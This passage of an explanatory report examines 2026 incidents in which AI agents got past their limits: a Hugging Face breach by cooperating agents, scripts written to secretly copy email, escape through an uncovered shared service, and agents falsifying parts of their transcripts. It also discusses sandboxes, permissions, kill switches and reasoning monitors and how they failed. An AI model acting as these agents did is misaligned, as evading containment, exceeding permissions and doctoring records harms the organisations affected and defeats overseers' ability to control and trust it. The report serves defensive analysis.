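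On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent, without breaking any barrier, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context (the text the model works from) and never ran them. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but is not certain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

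### Stronger models or weaker limits

One interpretation of these incidents is that models have become too capable for the limits around them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who said that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat as agents improve. The other interpretation is that companies never set the limits properly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this by reporting OpenAI's admission that it missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The incidents divide roughly as follows.

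| Incident | Intended limit | What happened to it | Points mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No internet, no contact between agents | Agents overcame it; staff had missed warnings | Both |
| AISI's test | Attack only the simulated network | No technical barrier existed | Weak limits |
| Irregular's test | No internet | Misconfigured | Weak limits |
| Public websites as go-betweens | Restricted web access | Agents found a way around it | Both |
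| Wikimedia | Bots need approval; outsiders can't break into its tools | Agents ignored the rule, but the technical barrier held | Weak limits, for the rule |
| Email scripts | No secret copying of email | Not put to the test | Neither |

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters that colleagues at OpenAI had warned management and the board that access to internal documents was too wide. Researchers also often changed internal testing tools without a thorough security check each time. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools.

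More of the incidents point to weak limits than to capability alone. But a test with the internet left open provides little evidence about whether a closed barrier would have held. The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence, because capable agents spent days working against a barrier that OpenAI expected to hold. It also caused the most clearly documented damage of these incidents.

AISI gave seven models the same kind of exercise, but the results do not clearly show whether capability affected how many unauthorised actions they took. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, GPT-5.6 Sol for two, and the other five models for none, a split The Hacker News calls "a count, not a rate". If those five were weaker, this would suggest that capability made the difference, but one Mythos 5 agent drove most of the actions, and AISI does not present the figures as a comparison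 between models.

The two interpretations are also closer than they look if, as Narayanan and Kapoor now accept, control has to keep pace with capability. OpenAI says it chose its controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. A shared password on an internal service was a modest risk until the programs that used it could search for unknown flaws, and then it became a serious one. A company that blames only poor set-up may repair the sandbox only once, while one that takes capability seriously will test it again before installing a stronger model.

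In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology journalist Glyn Moody (2026) argues that calling the agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The word does make it easy to forget that people set the impossible tasks and decided to continue the tests. But even without the word, it is still unclear how much the agents' skill contributed.

### Missing safeguards and missing denominators

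Many of these agents ran without the safeguards that customers get. When OpenAI later repeated part of its test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100 in early experiments. The incidents therefore overstate the risk from an ordinary customer's agent. But a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave about seven, and one may be enough to find a way out.

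OpenAI switched off the safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain the agents without them, so the missing safeguards don't excuse the sandbox's failure either. Developers need to test models this way to learn what they can do, so the strongest models will continue to run without some of their safeguards, at least during testing.

The reported totals are harder to interpret. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of the cases public. Nobody outside OpenAI can turn this into a rate without knowing the number of runs. Eighty failures would be 0.08% of 100,000 comparable runs, but 0.0008% of ten million. The rate also depends on what counts as losing control.

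AISI's figure is 10 out of 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate applies only to one exercise, which had an open internet connection and no cyber safeguards. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

A growing list of incidents does not prove that they are becoming more common, because companies and outside researchers also find older incidents when they look harder. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September, in the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

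METR says that independent investigators need complete records, the ability to rerun the models and a way to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Searching the training data would show how often such incidents happened during training, but not how often they happen in customers' offices. OpenAI's methods for provoking bad behaviour in tests don't show this either, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes.

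### Replacing instructions with permissions

An instruction affects only what an agent tries to do, so it doesn't block an action the way a missing permission does. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email. After several hours of work, the instruction drops out of the agent's context and the agent deletes the whole inbox. If its account had no permission to delete email, the agent could not have done this, even after forgetting the instruction.

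According to a November Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, giving the agents narrower credentials, and isolating test environments from daily banking systems.

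The banks also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so investigators don't have to depend on records that an agent can edit. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records.

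Some banks limit how long agents can keep working, which fits OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning made agents more likely to join the message board. A time limit also reduces the damage an agent can do before someone notices, but it stops honest agents in the middle of long jobs too. The News International's *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* reports that banks are also limiting how much work an agent can do.

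Shutting down an agent may not stop other programs it has started, so banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created. They are also testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection. With a backup, an employee who sees an alarm that may be false can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, instead of having to choose between risking an incident and interrupting the bank's business.

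Companies can also make more of an agent's actions reversible. They could hold its payments for an hour before sending them, or move the files it deletes to storage it can't erase. These measures don't require anyone to predict how the agent will go wrong, but they can't undo a data leak.

OpenAI has taken similar steps on a larger scale. It is restricting outbound connections, running risky code in separate virtual machines and adding a second, independent layer of network controls. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. If staff receive a severe alarm and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff had chosen not to pause it.

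If a strong agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, its chance of getting past all three is one in 8,000. But if 10,000 such agents try separately, there is a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can communicate, the others may then use the same route. A company that runs thousands of agents therefore has to isolate them from one another as well as contain each one.

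OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside assessors may notice a weak limit that the developer has become used to, but they can't stop an agent themselves.

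### Evidence that the limits work

The evidence is encouraging in places, but most of it comes from individual cases or from the companies themselves. In July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent that tried to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through a shared service that the controls did not cover.

The targets' own defences often held too. Wikimedia's note-taking tool withstood attempts to break into it, and the open-source maintainer refused the malicious code. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for protecting what attackers want. But Hugging Face's defences failed against hundreds of cooperating agents, and a small volunteer project may not have a maintainer who reads every change so carefully.

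Nothing escaped from AISI's sandbox, but that is weaker evidence of the sandbox's security than it first appears. The agents never tried to escape, because AISI had already given them the internet access they would otherwise have sought.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does less reliably than its predecessor.

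The hundredfold reduction is the most precise result because it compares behaviour with and without a safeguard. But the safeguard consists of the product's instructions and the software around the model, so the result mainly shows that models can become less likely to attempt an attack. It doesn't show that a sandbox would stop a model that still attempted one.

Even with the new controls, another OpenAI agent escaped during training on 20 September, according to California's lawsuit. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models, which the lawsuit claims lasted only five days. OpenAI rejects the accusations as California presents them. It points to its additional safeguards and published reports, and objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích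 systémů*.

No bank had suffered such an incident when Reuters published its report. This is weak evidence that the banks' new controls work, because some of the controls are only weeks or months old and the banks had no such incidents before introducing them either. The banks also use their agents for ordinary business, whereas OpenAI and AISI had told theirs to attack software.

Even a well-designed limit needs maintenance. The number of software flaws that researchers and companies disclose each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in The Indian Express. OpenAI's Linux system also writes repairs for the flaws it finds, and human experts review them. Stronger models may leave a company's limits more secure than before if the company installs these repairs within days, but if installation takes months, an agent's reach can grow even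 though nobody has changed its permissions.
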